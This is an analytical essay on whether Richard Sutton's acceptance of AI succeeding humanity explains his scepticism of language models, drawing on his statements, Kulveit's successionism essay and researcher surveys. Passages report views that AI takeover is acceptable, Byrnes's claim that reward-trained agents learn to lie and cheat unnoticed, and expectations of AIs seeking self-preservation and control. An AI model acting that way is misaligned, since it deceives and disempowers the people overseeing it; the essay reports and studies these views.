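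A tendency in a group is also weak evidence about any one member. Suppose that a value raises the chance that an expert will reject a technology from 50% to 60%, and never makes anyone less likely to reject it. Out of 100 experts who hold the value, 60 reject the technology, but 50 of them would have rejected it anyway. Someone who attributed one of the 60 rejections to the value would be wrong five times out of six. To do better, an observer would need to know about that expert's own reasoning, such as when they formed the view, what else could have led them to it, and how they responded when the evidence changed.

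## Competing explanations of Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton's doubts about language models are the opposite of what the simplest form of wishful thinking would produce. Wishful thinkers expect to get what they want. AI companies have bet most of their money on language models, so anyone who wants AI succession soon has reason to hope that the bet works out, but Sutton expects it to fail.

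Sutton's doubts about language models don't make him much less hopeful, because he expects another approach to work. The probability that AI reaches general intelligence by a given year is the probability that language models get there first plus the probability that something else does. Someone who wanted any kind of successor would tend to overestimate the sum, but someone who wanted a particular kind might overestimate the probability of that kind and underestimate the other, and the sum could still be about right.

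Sutton's forecast for humanlike AI looks ordinary. In a talk about his research programme, he put the chance of it arriving by 2030 at about one in four, according to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’*, which matches his 2015 slides. According to Jin, he told reporters in July 2026 that the industry's median estimate for general intelligence was 2040, and that it might come ten years earlier or twenty years later. His own forecast also reaches 50% in 2040. If his hopes were distorting his forecast, he would presumably expect successors sooner than his colleagues do.

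### Dread, indifference and a favourite successor

Fear is a more familiar motive for doubting machines. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described what he called the "heads in the sand" objection to the idea that machines could think, which is that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we had better hope and believe they are impossible. Turing thought that few people said this so openly, but that it affected most of those who considered the question. He expected the objection to be strong among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think it needed refuting, and suggested consolation instead.

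If dread makes people deny what machines can do, Sutton should judge language models more fairly than a frightened colleague would, because he accepts AI succession and has no human supremacy to defend. In his 2015 slides, he told his audience to "lose your sense of entitlement" and to include AIs in their "circle of empathy". Anyone who discounts his doubts because of his views on succession should discount a frightened researcher's doubts more.

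Yet Sutton's low opinion of human specialness could lead him to doubt language models without any wishful thinking. He told Sequoia Capital that it was "hubristic" to emphasise how people differ from other animals. When Huang pointed out that squirrels can't prove theorems, he answered that they don't have DVDs or iPods either. Someone who sees language, mathematics and schooling as late additions to an animal mind will be less impressed by a machine that has mastered them, and may also be less distressed by the thought of humanity losing first place. Sutton's doubts about language models and his attitude to succession would then have the same source, and neither would have caused the other. The same would be true if both came from his definition of intelligence.

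Indifference to whether people or machines run the future could instead make a person less careful about checking how close the machines are. Such a person might rely on an opinion formed years ago rather than test every new model, as someone who feared a takeover might. But checking less doesn't make a person more likely to be sceptical than optimistic, so it might explain why Sutton was slow to change his mind, but not why he was sceptical to begin with. He also has reasons to check that have nothing to do with human survival, since a mistake about language models could waste years of his work.

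If Sutton's views on succession produced his doubts about language models, they most likely did so because he prefers one kind of successor. He hopes for designed minds that people understand, and he complained to Patel that language models are "so uncontrolled, so unknown". If he would take no pride in a successor trained on internet text, he has a motive to believe that there will never be one, even if he welcomes AI succession in general.

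If this explanation is right, we would expect Sutton to call such a successor undesirable as well as unlikely, but he doesn't seem to have said so in public. When Sequoia Capital asked what would happen if his new company succeeded, he said that language models "might be at risk" but would get "a good run", which is how people talk about a product that a better one will replace. In his 2015 slides, he also asked people to sympathise with AIs, without excluding any kind.

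An older remark fits the explanation better. Sutton (2001) wrote that in AI a better system is not enough, because "it matters how the system was made". But his reason was practical. He argued that a system that depends on manual tuning can't grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads. People can assess that claim regardless of what kind of successor they would like.

### The order in which his views appeared

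A cause has to come before its effect, so the dates of Sutton's statements can rule out some explanations.

| Date | On how to build AI | On succession |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning | |
| March 2000 | Much of mental activity consists of making predictions | |
| November 2001 | An AI system must be able to verify its own knowledge | |
| January 2015 | General methods beat human design in the long run | People should share power with AIs |
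| March 2019 | "The Bitter Lesson" | |
| July 2023 | | "We should not resist succession" |
| 2024 | Researchers overlook what their methods can't do | Biological extinction is "not the point" |
| September 2025 | Language models start in the wrong place | Succession is inevitable, and people should be proud of it |

Sutton thought the mind was largely prediction, and language models make predictions, but he already had a particular kind of prediction in mind in 2000, such as predicting which state and reward will follow if an agent takes a certain action (Sutton, 2000). Twenty-five years later he told Patel that predicting what a person would say is different from predicting what will happen. This was an old distinction that he had not invented to deal with language models.

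The closest early match to Sutton's present argument is his essay *Verification, The Key to AI*, dated 15 November 2001. Sutton (2001) proposed that a machine can build up and keep knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge without human help. His targets included CYC, a large database of facts that people had to maintain. Such a database might state that birds have wings, but it could not check whether they do. Sutton now makes nearly the same complaint about language models when he says they lack ground truth.

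By January 2015 he was expressing both views in a single talk. He gave it on 3 January at a conference in Puerto Rico, according to the programme published by the Future of Life Institute, which helped organise the event. In his slides he contrasted "design", which relies on human intuition, with "meta-design", which leaves the details to computation and data, and wrote that meta-design had been more successful in the long run. This became the thesis of "The Bitter Lesson". He also set out his own plan, in which robots would generate experience and a program would learn to predict and control what they sensed. Question-answering systems based on the web appeared only in a list of other approaches, next to brain emulation and genetic algorithms. The last topic was "The hard problem: Sharing power".

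Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes a 2015 talk in which Sutton asked listeners to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone. He then asked whether it would matter so much if other minds outlasted humanity.

Sutton's criticisms of language models can't have caused his acceptance of succession, because he had accepted it by 2015, before anyone had built a large language model. His acceptance could have contributed to the criticisms, but so could his commitment to reinforcement learning. That commitment goes back at least to his thesis, which the biographical entry *Richard S. Sutton* dates to 1984.

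The premises behind Sutton's criticisms of language models are about thirteen years older than his first known remarks on succession. If accepting succession led him to those premises, he must have accepted it by 2001 without leaving an obvious record. That is possible, since people often hold an opinion for years before anyone asks about it, and the 2015 slides read like a settled position.

### Commitment, money and dissent

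An open-minded researcher and a committed one can give the same arguments, but they should respond differently to surprises. Language models surprised Sutton, who counts fluent language as about a quarter of intelligence. If researchers achieved that quarter earlier than he expected, he should have moved up his forecast for achieving the whole, yet he still gives 2040 as the date for a 50% chance.

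According to Jin, Sutton said the past eight years had disappointed him because the industry concentrated on human data and neglected learning from experience. On this account, progress on one quarter of the problem held back progress on the other three. The explanation is coherent, but it is also the one a committed reinforcement learning researcher would find most appealing.

Sutton is clearly committed to his own line of research. In 2021 he and three colleagues published a paper proposing that maximising reward may be enough to understand intelligence. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) includes an interview about the paper. In the verification essay, his example of a program that improved its own judgment was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program built on his own temporal difference learning. He told Sequoia Capital that he had kept working on his research when he had cancer and expected to live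 only a few months. He recalled a saying, which he attributed to Benjamin Franklin, that people do things out of either habit or vanity, and thought his own motive was more like habit.

Loyalty to reinforcement learning doesn't explain everything Sutton says. According to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote when he left Keen Technologies in July 2026 that current deep learning methods were "weak and inefficient" and needed "fundamentally new ideas". That criticism applies to the neural networks that reinforcement learning researchers use as well as to language models. If loyalty were his only motive, he would more likely have exempted his own field's methods.

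Sutton's financial stake is substantial but recent, since it began when he joined Keen in 2023. Jin reported that Oak Lab is a for-profit company, and that Sutton said fundraising was going well because the market was looking for whatever comes after language models. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he mentioned that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing. Nichols (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* that the firm was one of Oak Lab's investors by December. It makes sense to treat the interview as partly a sales pitch.

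But a stake acquired in 2023 can't explain an argument from 2001, and the company may be a result of his beliefs. He began the verification essay by admitting that it is a bit unseemly for a researcher to claim a special insight into how his field should proceed, since he could simply pursue it and show what it produces. Founding Oak Lab is one way to pursue such an insight.

In the interview with his future investors, Sutton called language models an amazing breakthrough, and his co-founder said that Oak Lab's methods could help the people who build them. If money had shaped Sutton's claims about these models, they should have become harsher as he raised it. Money may have had more effect on how he talks about humans. In his 2015 slides, he wrote that ordinary humans would inevitably be less important. When one of the investors asked in 2026 whether Oak Lab's success would make humans irrelevant,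 he said, "I don't think that's true at all." The two statements are compatible, but the second is much more reassuring.

Sutton may doubt language models partly because he enjoys disagreeing with his field. He told Patel that he was "content being out of sync with my field", perhaps for decades, because he had occasionally turned out to be right. He described himself as a classicist rather than a contrarian, meaning that he looks to what earlier thinkers in many fields believed about the mind. "I'm not weird. The field is weird," he said in the later interview.

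These remarks show that he is comfortable with dissent, which helps a person keep an unpopular opinion but doesn't determine what that opinion is. Sutton told reporters in July that the industry was fortunately turning back towards learning from experience, and predicted that in eight years this approach would have as much recognition as language models have now. He seemed pleased about this, whereas someone who valued dissent for its own sake would be sorry to see others start to agree.

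### Sutton on his rivals' motives

Sutton readily attributes other people's technical opinions to what they wanted to be true. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he recalled that a program based on massive search beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that the researchers who had built human knowledge into their programs "were not good losers" because they had wanted methods based on human input to win. In 2026, he told Sequoia Capital that people fond of human knowledge had come to want it to win, and so had tried to dismiss learning. He also joked that AI researchers use so much energy to show that "they're real men".

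Sutton gives a similar account of people who want to restrain AI. In a speech in Edmonton, he said that fear drives the arguments for central control of AI, just as it drives those for central control of people, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

By this standard, Sutton's own wishes are relevant too. He told Patel that he was "always hoping or rooting for the simple basic principles", and he told Sequoia Capital that the success of AlphaGo and AlphaZero made him feel vindicated. "The Bitter Lesson" itself refers to "psychological commitments" to one approach or the other. Sutton objects that no animal learns by supervised learning, which is how language models first learn. This resembles the defeated chess researchers' complaint that search was not how people played chess, though Sutton adds that animals should inspire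 AI research without constraining it.

Sutton has noticed the parallel. He told Sequoia Capital that he must come across as someone who loves learning and wants to dismiss prior knowledge. He said his real interest is the mind, which needs both, and that he stresses learning because everyone else neglects it.

Sutton's preference for simple principles can explain why he ranks language models above the old rule-based programs and below learning from experience. Hand-written rules had dominated work on language, and he found it gratifying that neural networks replaced them. But learning from experience needs even less human help, so the same preference favours it over language models. His acceptance of succession explains this ranking far less well.

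Someone can have a real motive for believing something and still be right. Sutton hoped general methods would win at chess and Go, and they did.

### Whether the work produced the acceptance

Sutton's work may instead have shaped his values, since a person who has spent a lifetime building AI has good reason to come to accept where it leads. Jan Kulveit described how this might happen in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025).

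Kulveit begins with people who work on AI and know the basic argument for worrying about it, that humans would struggle to stay in control of much more powerful minds. These people also want to think of themselves as good, and the conflict causes a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. He adds other sources of strain, such as grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction and the wish to be on the winning side.

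People constantly recombine ideas and pass them on, and an idea that relieves a common discomfort will spread whether or not it is true. Kulveit expects the successful ones to portray AI builders as heroes with history on their side and a good future ahead. Claims that could be combined in this way already exist, including that succession is inevitable and that AIs are humanity's children. He quotes Sutton as an example of the second. He acknowledges that welcoming succession is less common than other ways builders make themselves feel better, such as deciding that the risk is low or that good people had better build AI first.

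This account could give Sutton's two views a common cause. His career in reinforcement learning would have made him doubt a rival method and given him a reason to feel at ease about what his own method might produce. He would then hold both views without either having influenced the other. The wish to be a hero might even add to his doubts, since he would deserve less credit for a successor that came from somebody else's method.

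The evidence for this is mixed. Kulveit expects the discomfort to grow as general intelligence gets nearer and to be strongest in people close to its development. By 2015, Sutton had been in the field for over thirty years, and he knew the arguments about risk, since he complained in his slides that many people at the conference were trying to make AI slavery work. But he doesn't seem to have become much more accepting of AI succession since then. He told Jacobin for its January 2024 article that human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans", which is close to what he was saying in 2015. If relief from growing discomfort were the main cause, we would expect a clearer trend.

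*Diary of a Doomer* gives another reason for caution. It recounts starting a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013 without knowing whether researchers would have good answers to the worry about extinction, would look forward to extinction, or would never have thought about it. Most had never thought about it. People who haven't considered a danger have no discomfort to relieve, so Kulveit's mechanism can't have been common among those researchers, though it may have become so later.

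Kulveit also tries to explain why an idea spreads through a population, which is different from explaining why a particular person first adopted it. Sutton is one of the people others get the idea from.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment that someone could write a very similar essay about belief in AI safety. He also thought it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. As an example, another commenter mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people are drawn to the idea of AI risk partly because it makes them feel they have a momentous secret. A third, who admired the essay, wondered whether believing that doom is very likely might be comforting, since further bad news hurts less and one's own failures matter less.

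Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of belief in doom and had notes for an essay on it. He had used one ideology as his example because readers get lost in a purely abstract account, but he accepted that several examples would have been better. He gave two reasons for singling out successionism. First, it doesn't help people predict events or cooperate, so its popularity needs another explanation. Second, questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding arguments for almost any position. He said that almost no philosophers endorse the versions he discussed.

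The point about hard questions is good because motives have the most influence where the evidence is least decisive. But forecasts of doom are also hard to check, so the point doesn't answer Ngo. Kulveit's remark about philosophers is an impression, and he gave no count to support it. His case for treating successionism differently rests largely on his belief that it is false, and someone who disagreed could use the same mechanism against him. His account is therefore more useful for suggesting where a bias might lie than for showing that a particular person has one.

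### How the explanations rank

The table lists the explanations from best supported to worst.

| Explanation of Sutton's doubts | What it predicts | How well this fits |
|---|---|---|
| He applied old arguments to a new case | He made similar objections to earlier systems | Very well. He made them in 2001 |
| Decades of commitment to reinforcement learning | He judges rival methods more harshly | Well, though he criticises deep learning in general |
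| A low opinion of what sets humans apart | Language and schooling count for little | Fairly well. He often says so |
| A financial stake | His claims become harsher as he raises money | Poorly. He made some concessions |
| Pleasure in dissent | He regrets it when others come round | Poorly. He seems pleased |
| Acceptance of succession | He expects AI unusually early, or objects to language models as successors | Poorly. He has done neither in public |

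The first two explanations are hard to separate, because Sutton developed his arguments while working on reinforcement learning. People also commit to methods because arguments persuade them, so it would be a mistake to treat his arguments as a disguise for his own commitment.

The financial stake ranks above acceptance of succession because it would at least give Sutton a motive to doubt language models. Oak Lab benefits if investors think language models have reached their limit, whereas someone who welcomes AI successors could be just as happy if the models had not reached it. Acceptance of succession ranks low because there is a lack of evidence for that explanation, but a preference for one kind of successor would be easy to miss if nobody asked about it.

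Some missing evidence could change this order. Sutton has published no probability that language models in particular will reach general intelligence, so nobody can check how his opinion of them changed as they improved. Evidence of what he thought of the first large language models before he joined Keen would also help, because he had less to gain from their failure then. Jin reported that Sutton advises young researchers to write a page of notes every day to question their own thinking. If he follows his own advice, his notebooks from those years might show when his doubts began and what prompted them.

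An interviewer could also ask Sutton to imagine a language model that had learned to keep learning, had reached general intelligence and was about to take over from humanity. If he said he would be just as proud of it as of a machine that had learned everything from experience, his doubts would be much less likely to come from a preference for his own kind of successor.

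## Whether the two attitudes go together among other researchers

If accepting AI succession tends to make researchers doubt language models, those who accept it should doubt the models more often than other researchers do. Well-known people in the field have held each of the four possible combinations of the two attitudes, though some fit their category only loosely. The years shown are when they made the statements.

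| | Doubts that systems built on language models can reach general intelligence | Thinks they can, or may |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts succession** | Richard Sutton (2025), Ben Goertzel (2010 and 2023) | Matthew Barnett (2023–24), with reservations |
| **Fears or opposes it** | Gary Marcus (2022 and 2023), Steven Byrnes (2025) | Yoshua Bengio (2023), Geoffrey Hinton (2023) |

In a 2010 manifesto, Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, looked forward to sentient AI and to humans merging with technology. In 2023 he concluded that improving language models step by step was not a viable route to human-level AI. His doubts are milder than Sutton's, though, because he thought language models could be a significant part of a human-level system.

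Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. A year later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He worried mainly about harm from the careless use of unreliable machines, so he opposes a reckless AI industry more clearly than he opposes succession.

Bengio, who like Hinton is a founder of modern neural networks, had expected human-level AI to take several decades or even a century. In 2023 he shortened this to between 5 and 20 years, citing ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hinton arrived at the same range that spring. Neither said that language models would be enough by themselves, which is why the table says "or may". Both men became alarmed at about the time they shortened their forecasts, whereas Sutton kept his dates nearly unchanged as the same models improved.

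### Byrnes, who shares Sutton's forecast and fears it

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, agrees with many of Sutton's technical views. He expects general intelligence to come from a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet, not from language models. He expects this AI to learn continually by reinforcement learning, as he thinks the human brain does.

In April 2025 Byrnes replied to an essay by Sutton and David Silver, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that announced an "era of experience". He took their programme seriously as a route to powerful AI, but argued that they had no workable plan for making the result safe, because an agent that learns from rewards for its outward behaviour will learn to lie and cheat whenever it can do so unnoticed. He thinks people would suffer the same result whether the agent consciously pursues reward or has come to find ruthlessness natural.

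Byrnes is not committed to permanent human rule, however. One plan he has discussed, which he calls perhaps the least bad of the plausible options, is to give AIs humanlike social and moral drives, then trust whatever they come to want after learning and reflection. Unlike Sutton, whose hopes rest on minds that their makers understand, Byrnes bases his hopes on minds that care about others. He says a future without friendship, compassion or connection would be bad, however capable its inhabitants were.

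Byrnes shares Sutton's doubts about language models but not his calm about AI succession, so a person can hold those doubts without accepting succession. Sutton's own doubts may still depend on his acceptance of succession, since two people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

Byrnes also has a professional stake in the question. He studies the safety of brain-like AI, and his work would matter less if language models reached AGI first. The other three doubters in the table are in a similar position. Sutton works on reinforcement learning, Goertzel has designed his own AGI architecture, and Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Among these four, doubt about language models is more closely associated with preferring another method than with any opinion about humanity's future. But the doubts may have led to the preference, and four people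 are too few to establish a pattern.

### Barnett, and what Kulveit's theory predicts

Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, comes closest to being a successionist who expects language models to be enough. In 2023 he and a colleague proposed a way to estimate when AI would transform the economy, based on how steadily text prediction improves as developers add computing power. The method makes sense only if better text prediction can lead to AI that transforms the economy.

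Barnett has also questioned whether a takeover by AI would be as great a loss as other catastrophes. He pointed out that an asteroid would leave nobody behind, whereas AIs that replaced humans would be beings of some kind. Total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who exists, gives human values no inherent priority over those of AIs. He concluded that speeding up AI would be right under some plausible versions of the theory. Barnett is arguing from what a moral theory implies, and he expresses less emotion than Sutton, who spoke of pride.

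Jan Kulveit's theory implies that Barnett's combination of attitudes should be common. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the idea of succession appeals to people because it relieves their distress about AI's risks. People who expect today's models to reach general intelligence soon should feel this distress most, and so should get the most relief from deciding that succession is fine. If Kulveit is right, people who are confident in language models should be more likely to accept succession, and Sutton would be an exception.

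### People who do not fit the table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has described language models as an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build systems with a model of the physical world. He doesn't accept succession, because he doesn't expect it. He thinks engineers can design intelligent machines that stay under human direction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites him as putting the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at effectively zero. Like Sutton, he is calm about AI, doubts language models and has founded a company to build an alternative, but the two are calm for different reasons.

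The economist Robin Hanson accepts the value claim more readily than most. In 2023 he urged people to think of advanced AIs as their descendants. He also expects human-level AI to take a long time, but he doubts the pace of the whole field, not language models in particular, so his views don't show whether the two attitudes go together. Neither do those of Larry Page and Daniel Faggella, who are known for their views on succession but not for any forecast about language models.

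Hinton's position has changed since 2023. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that people would not be able to keep more intelligent machines submissive, and proposed giving the machines something like maternal instincts. He compared people to a baby, which gets its way with a far more capable mother because she cares about it. Under this proposal, people survive and do well but are no longer in charge. That is a form of succession, and he recommends it as the best hope of avoiding extinction. The row for people who fear or oppose succession therefore includes both those who want humans to remain in charge and those who would settle for being looked after.

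### Bengio on his own motives

Bengio had come across the arguments about catastrophic risk well before 2023 but had not acted on them. He wrote that year that they were hard to accept because accepting them meant questioning his own role and the value of his work, and that most people in his position want to see themselves as fundamentally good. He has since said that the arrival of ChatGPT and concern about the world his grandson would live in changed his mind.

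Bengio's account of his earlier motives may be wrong, since he gave it in hindsight and people often can't see their own motives. But it is more credible than a flattering account would be, because he gained little by admitting that he had avoided thinking about a danger for years.

Bengio describes an attachment to his research that made him underrate a risk, and that attachment had nothing to do with approving of succession. If his experience is typical, the first place to look for bias in a researcher is what that researcher has built. This would apply to Sutton too, although his attachment to learning from experience gave him a reason to doubt what language models could do, while Bengio's research gave him none because language models are neural networks.

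### Why a list of names cannot measure a correlation

The table includes people who are famous, outspoken or useful as examples. Choosing people this way can create a correlation where none exists.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers accept succession and 900 don't, and that three-quarters of each group doubt language models. Accepting succession is then unrelated to doubting language models. A journalist lists everyone known either for accepting succession or for believing in language models. The list includes all 100 people who accept succession, 75 of whom doubt language models. It also includes 225 people who don't accept succession, none of whom doubt language models, because they were listed for believing in them. Accepting succession and doubting language models therefore seem closely connected on the list, but only because of how the journalist chose the names.

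Even without this kind of selection, finding four successionists who all doubt language models would be weak evidence that the two views are linked. If 76% of all researchers doubt language models and the views are unrelated, the chance that four successionists picked at random all do so is 0.76⁴, or 33%.

The number of people needed to detect a correlation r in a random sample is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

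The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a correlation of that size, at 80%. The formula gives 85 people for a moderate correlation of 0.3 and 783 for a weak one of 0.1, which is a realistic size for the effect of values on an expert's judgment. The table has seven people, and they are not a random sample.

### How common doubts about language models are

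Sutton told Patel that he was content to be out of step with his field, but he may be less out of step on language models than that suggests. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) summarises a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

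Field found much the same in a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning paradigms could produce AGI, which he defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. One respondent wrote that no neural technique, including language models, could ever produce it.

Neither question is exactly about language models. "Scaling up current approaches" might mean making the same models larger, and a researcher could reject that and still expect a language model with better memory and more reinforcement learning to succeed. "Existing paradigms" is broader because it also covers reinforcement learning. Sutton could have agreed or disagreed with that statement, depending on whether he counted his own field as an existing paradigm that still needs new ideas.

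An older survey suggests why a sceptic might feel isolated. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 language technology researchers whether scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed. The respondents had guessed 47%, perhaps because the enthusiasts for scale were louder or had more money.

All these answers date from 2025 or earlier, and a survey taken today might find fewer doubters. But when Patel interviewed Sutton in September 2025, most academic researchers probably doubted that current methods would lead to general intelligence, so Sutton's doubts need less explaining than an unusual opinion would. He is unusual in thinking that language models were the wrong place to start, and none of these surveys asked about that.

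### Whether forecasts follow wishes

Researchers have looked for wishful thinking in AI forecasts most directly by comparing the predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made over several decades, did not cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths. They were testing a popular theory that people who long for a technology, perhaps because they hope it will save them from death, predict that it will arrive just before they are due to die.

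Armstrong and Sotala did find that more than a third of the forecasters, whenever they were writing, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. That is close enough to be exciting and far enough away that the forecasts won't soon be proved wrong. The result is evidence against bias from the wish to live to see AI, but it is little evidence about other wishes. It is also an average, so if some forecasters hoped to see AI and others dreaded it, their biases could have cancelled out.

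The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.25 gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while Sutton gives 50% for understanding intelligence by 2040. His forecast is noticeably more optimistic than the panel's, which weakens the case that his hopes have not affected his dates.

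However, the institute's target is a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all their desk work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Sutton's target is scientific understanding, which could come years before or after such a product. His forecast is also less of an outlier when compared with other surveys. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at major conferences or in journals, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

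The AI Impacts survey also shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Its respondents gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Outperforming humans at every task is nearly the same achievement, but the dates they gave for the two are 69 years apart. A wording effect that large would make any effect of values on such forecasts hard to detect.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in the Forecasting Research Institute panel's earlier forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to the uncertainty that each expert expressed. If values lead some experts to forecast earlier dates than others, that effect is part of the disagreement between experts, as are the effects of differences in knowledge, method and temperament.

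Serious disagreement can also persist between people who want the same thing. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical of the danger, to discuss their differences for several weeks. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%, both hardly changed from the start. The two groups' estimates for a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. The dispute was largely about how fast the world can change. A person could arrive at 0.12% without welcoming the end of humanity, so a similar gap between two experts is not a sign that one of them welcomes it.

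### What researchers want and what they expect

O'Donovan and colleagues carried out the largest survey that touches on both values and expectations. In the summer of 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither.

Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Of all respondents, 29% wanted this and about four in ten did not, according to Tech Brew (2025). Those who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5%, against 1% of those who thought it was not inevitable) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

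So belief that AGI will come is associated with more enthusiasm and more fear. Someone who expects little from AI has little reason to hurry it or dread it, which makes a researcher's expectations a poor guide to their values. If belief that AGI is inevitable indicates confidence in language models, the correlation runs opposite to Sutton's combination of views. But the two beliefs may differ, since Sutton would presumably also say that AGI is inevitable.

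Field's survey comes closest to the question about Sutton because he asked the same people what they believed about the technology and what they wanted from it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale and said when, if ever, people should build AGI.

Their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, that users could always switch off an AI that misbehaved, and that others exaggerated the risks. They tended to want AGI soon. People in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution. On average, those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about switching AIs off 3.4 out of 5, and those who never wanted AGI rated it 1.8.

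Those in Field's sample who wanted AGI soon therefore also tended to expect people to stay in control. Most of these enthusiasts seem to be calm because, like LeCun and unlike Sutton, they don't foresee a takeover. Counting supporters of rapid development as supporters of succession would badly misstate how many people support succession.

Of the nine statements, the two most relevant to Sutton were that existing methods can produce AGI and that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. The second is part of what Sutton believes, since he wants people to extend their empathy to AIs. Of Field's respondents, 57% agreed with the second statement and 21% disagreed, and Field reports that it "correlates minimally with other beliefs". If moral concern for AIs made people doubt current methods, or trust them, the two statements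 should have correlated.

This is mild evidence against a strong connection. By the formula above, a random sample of 111 would reliably detect a correlation of about 0.26 or more, but could easily miss a weaker one. Thinking that AIs might deserve moral concern is also very different from thinking that they should take over, just as many people believe that animals matter but would not want them to govern. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found the milder view similarly widespread, with about two-thirds of the 254 AI researchers who answered thinking that sentient AI capable of suffering could exist one day.

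In Field's breakdown by profession, safety researchers gave the statement about existing methods an average of 3.57, well above academics (2.40) and engineers and researchers in industry (2.29). The people most worried about AI were therefore the most confident in current methods. Turing's "heads in the sand" objection would lead us to expect the opposite. An obvious explanation is that people who think dangerous AI is near have more reason to work on safety. But the group was tiny, probably about seven people, since every average Field gives for it is a whole number of sevenths.

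### How many researchers accept succession

Some people online say that 5 to 10% of people in AI would accept humanity's replacement. The figure appears to come from Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who named successionism. In 2023 he recalled that, of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction risk, more than 5% had argued that human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and about another 5% had argued that it would be good.

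Critch's recollection is good evidence that such people exist and that he had met several, but it gives only a very rough percentage. He didn't say how many conversations he was counting, and he didn't choose the people at random. People willing to discuss extinction with a safety researcher are probably more interested in the subject than most, and a colleague who defends extinction is easier to remember than one who changes the subject. Some of those who defended it may also have been arguing for fun.

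Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as saying that few people hold the belief but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier knows Silicon Valley well and is one of its most persistent critics. His remark fits what Larry Page has reportedly said. But Lanier gives no number, and the number of influential believers is as uncertain as the total.

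Nobody can infer the figure from surveys about risk, because a researcher who gives an outcome like extinction a 5% chance may find that risk intolerable or may not mind it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that every respondent to its 2023 survey answered two questions about such outcomes, drawn from four wordings, and that the median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth. Even among the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, about half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

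O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control, and 1.0% human disempowerment. Most of the other researchers named dangers they thought closer, such as malicious use or misinformation, and many presumably don't expect succession at all, so their answers aren't evidence that they would accept it.

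Counting how often people predict succession doesn't help either. *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke down public arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning and found six speakers who argued that AI would make humans obsolete and become a successor species, but it lists their arguments on the pessimistic side of the debate.

The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of how it framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others who dismiss extinction risk also declined, the survey would overstate how worried the field is. Acceptance of succession may be even harder to measure, because people may not want to admit to it, even anonymously.

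### The survey that would settle the matter

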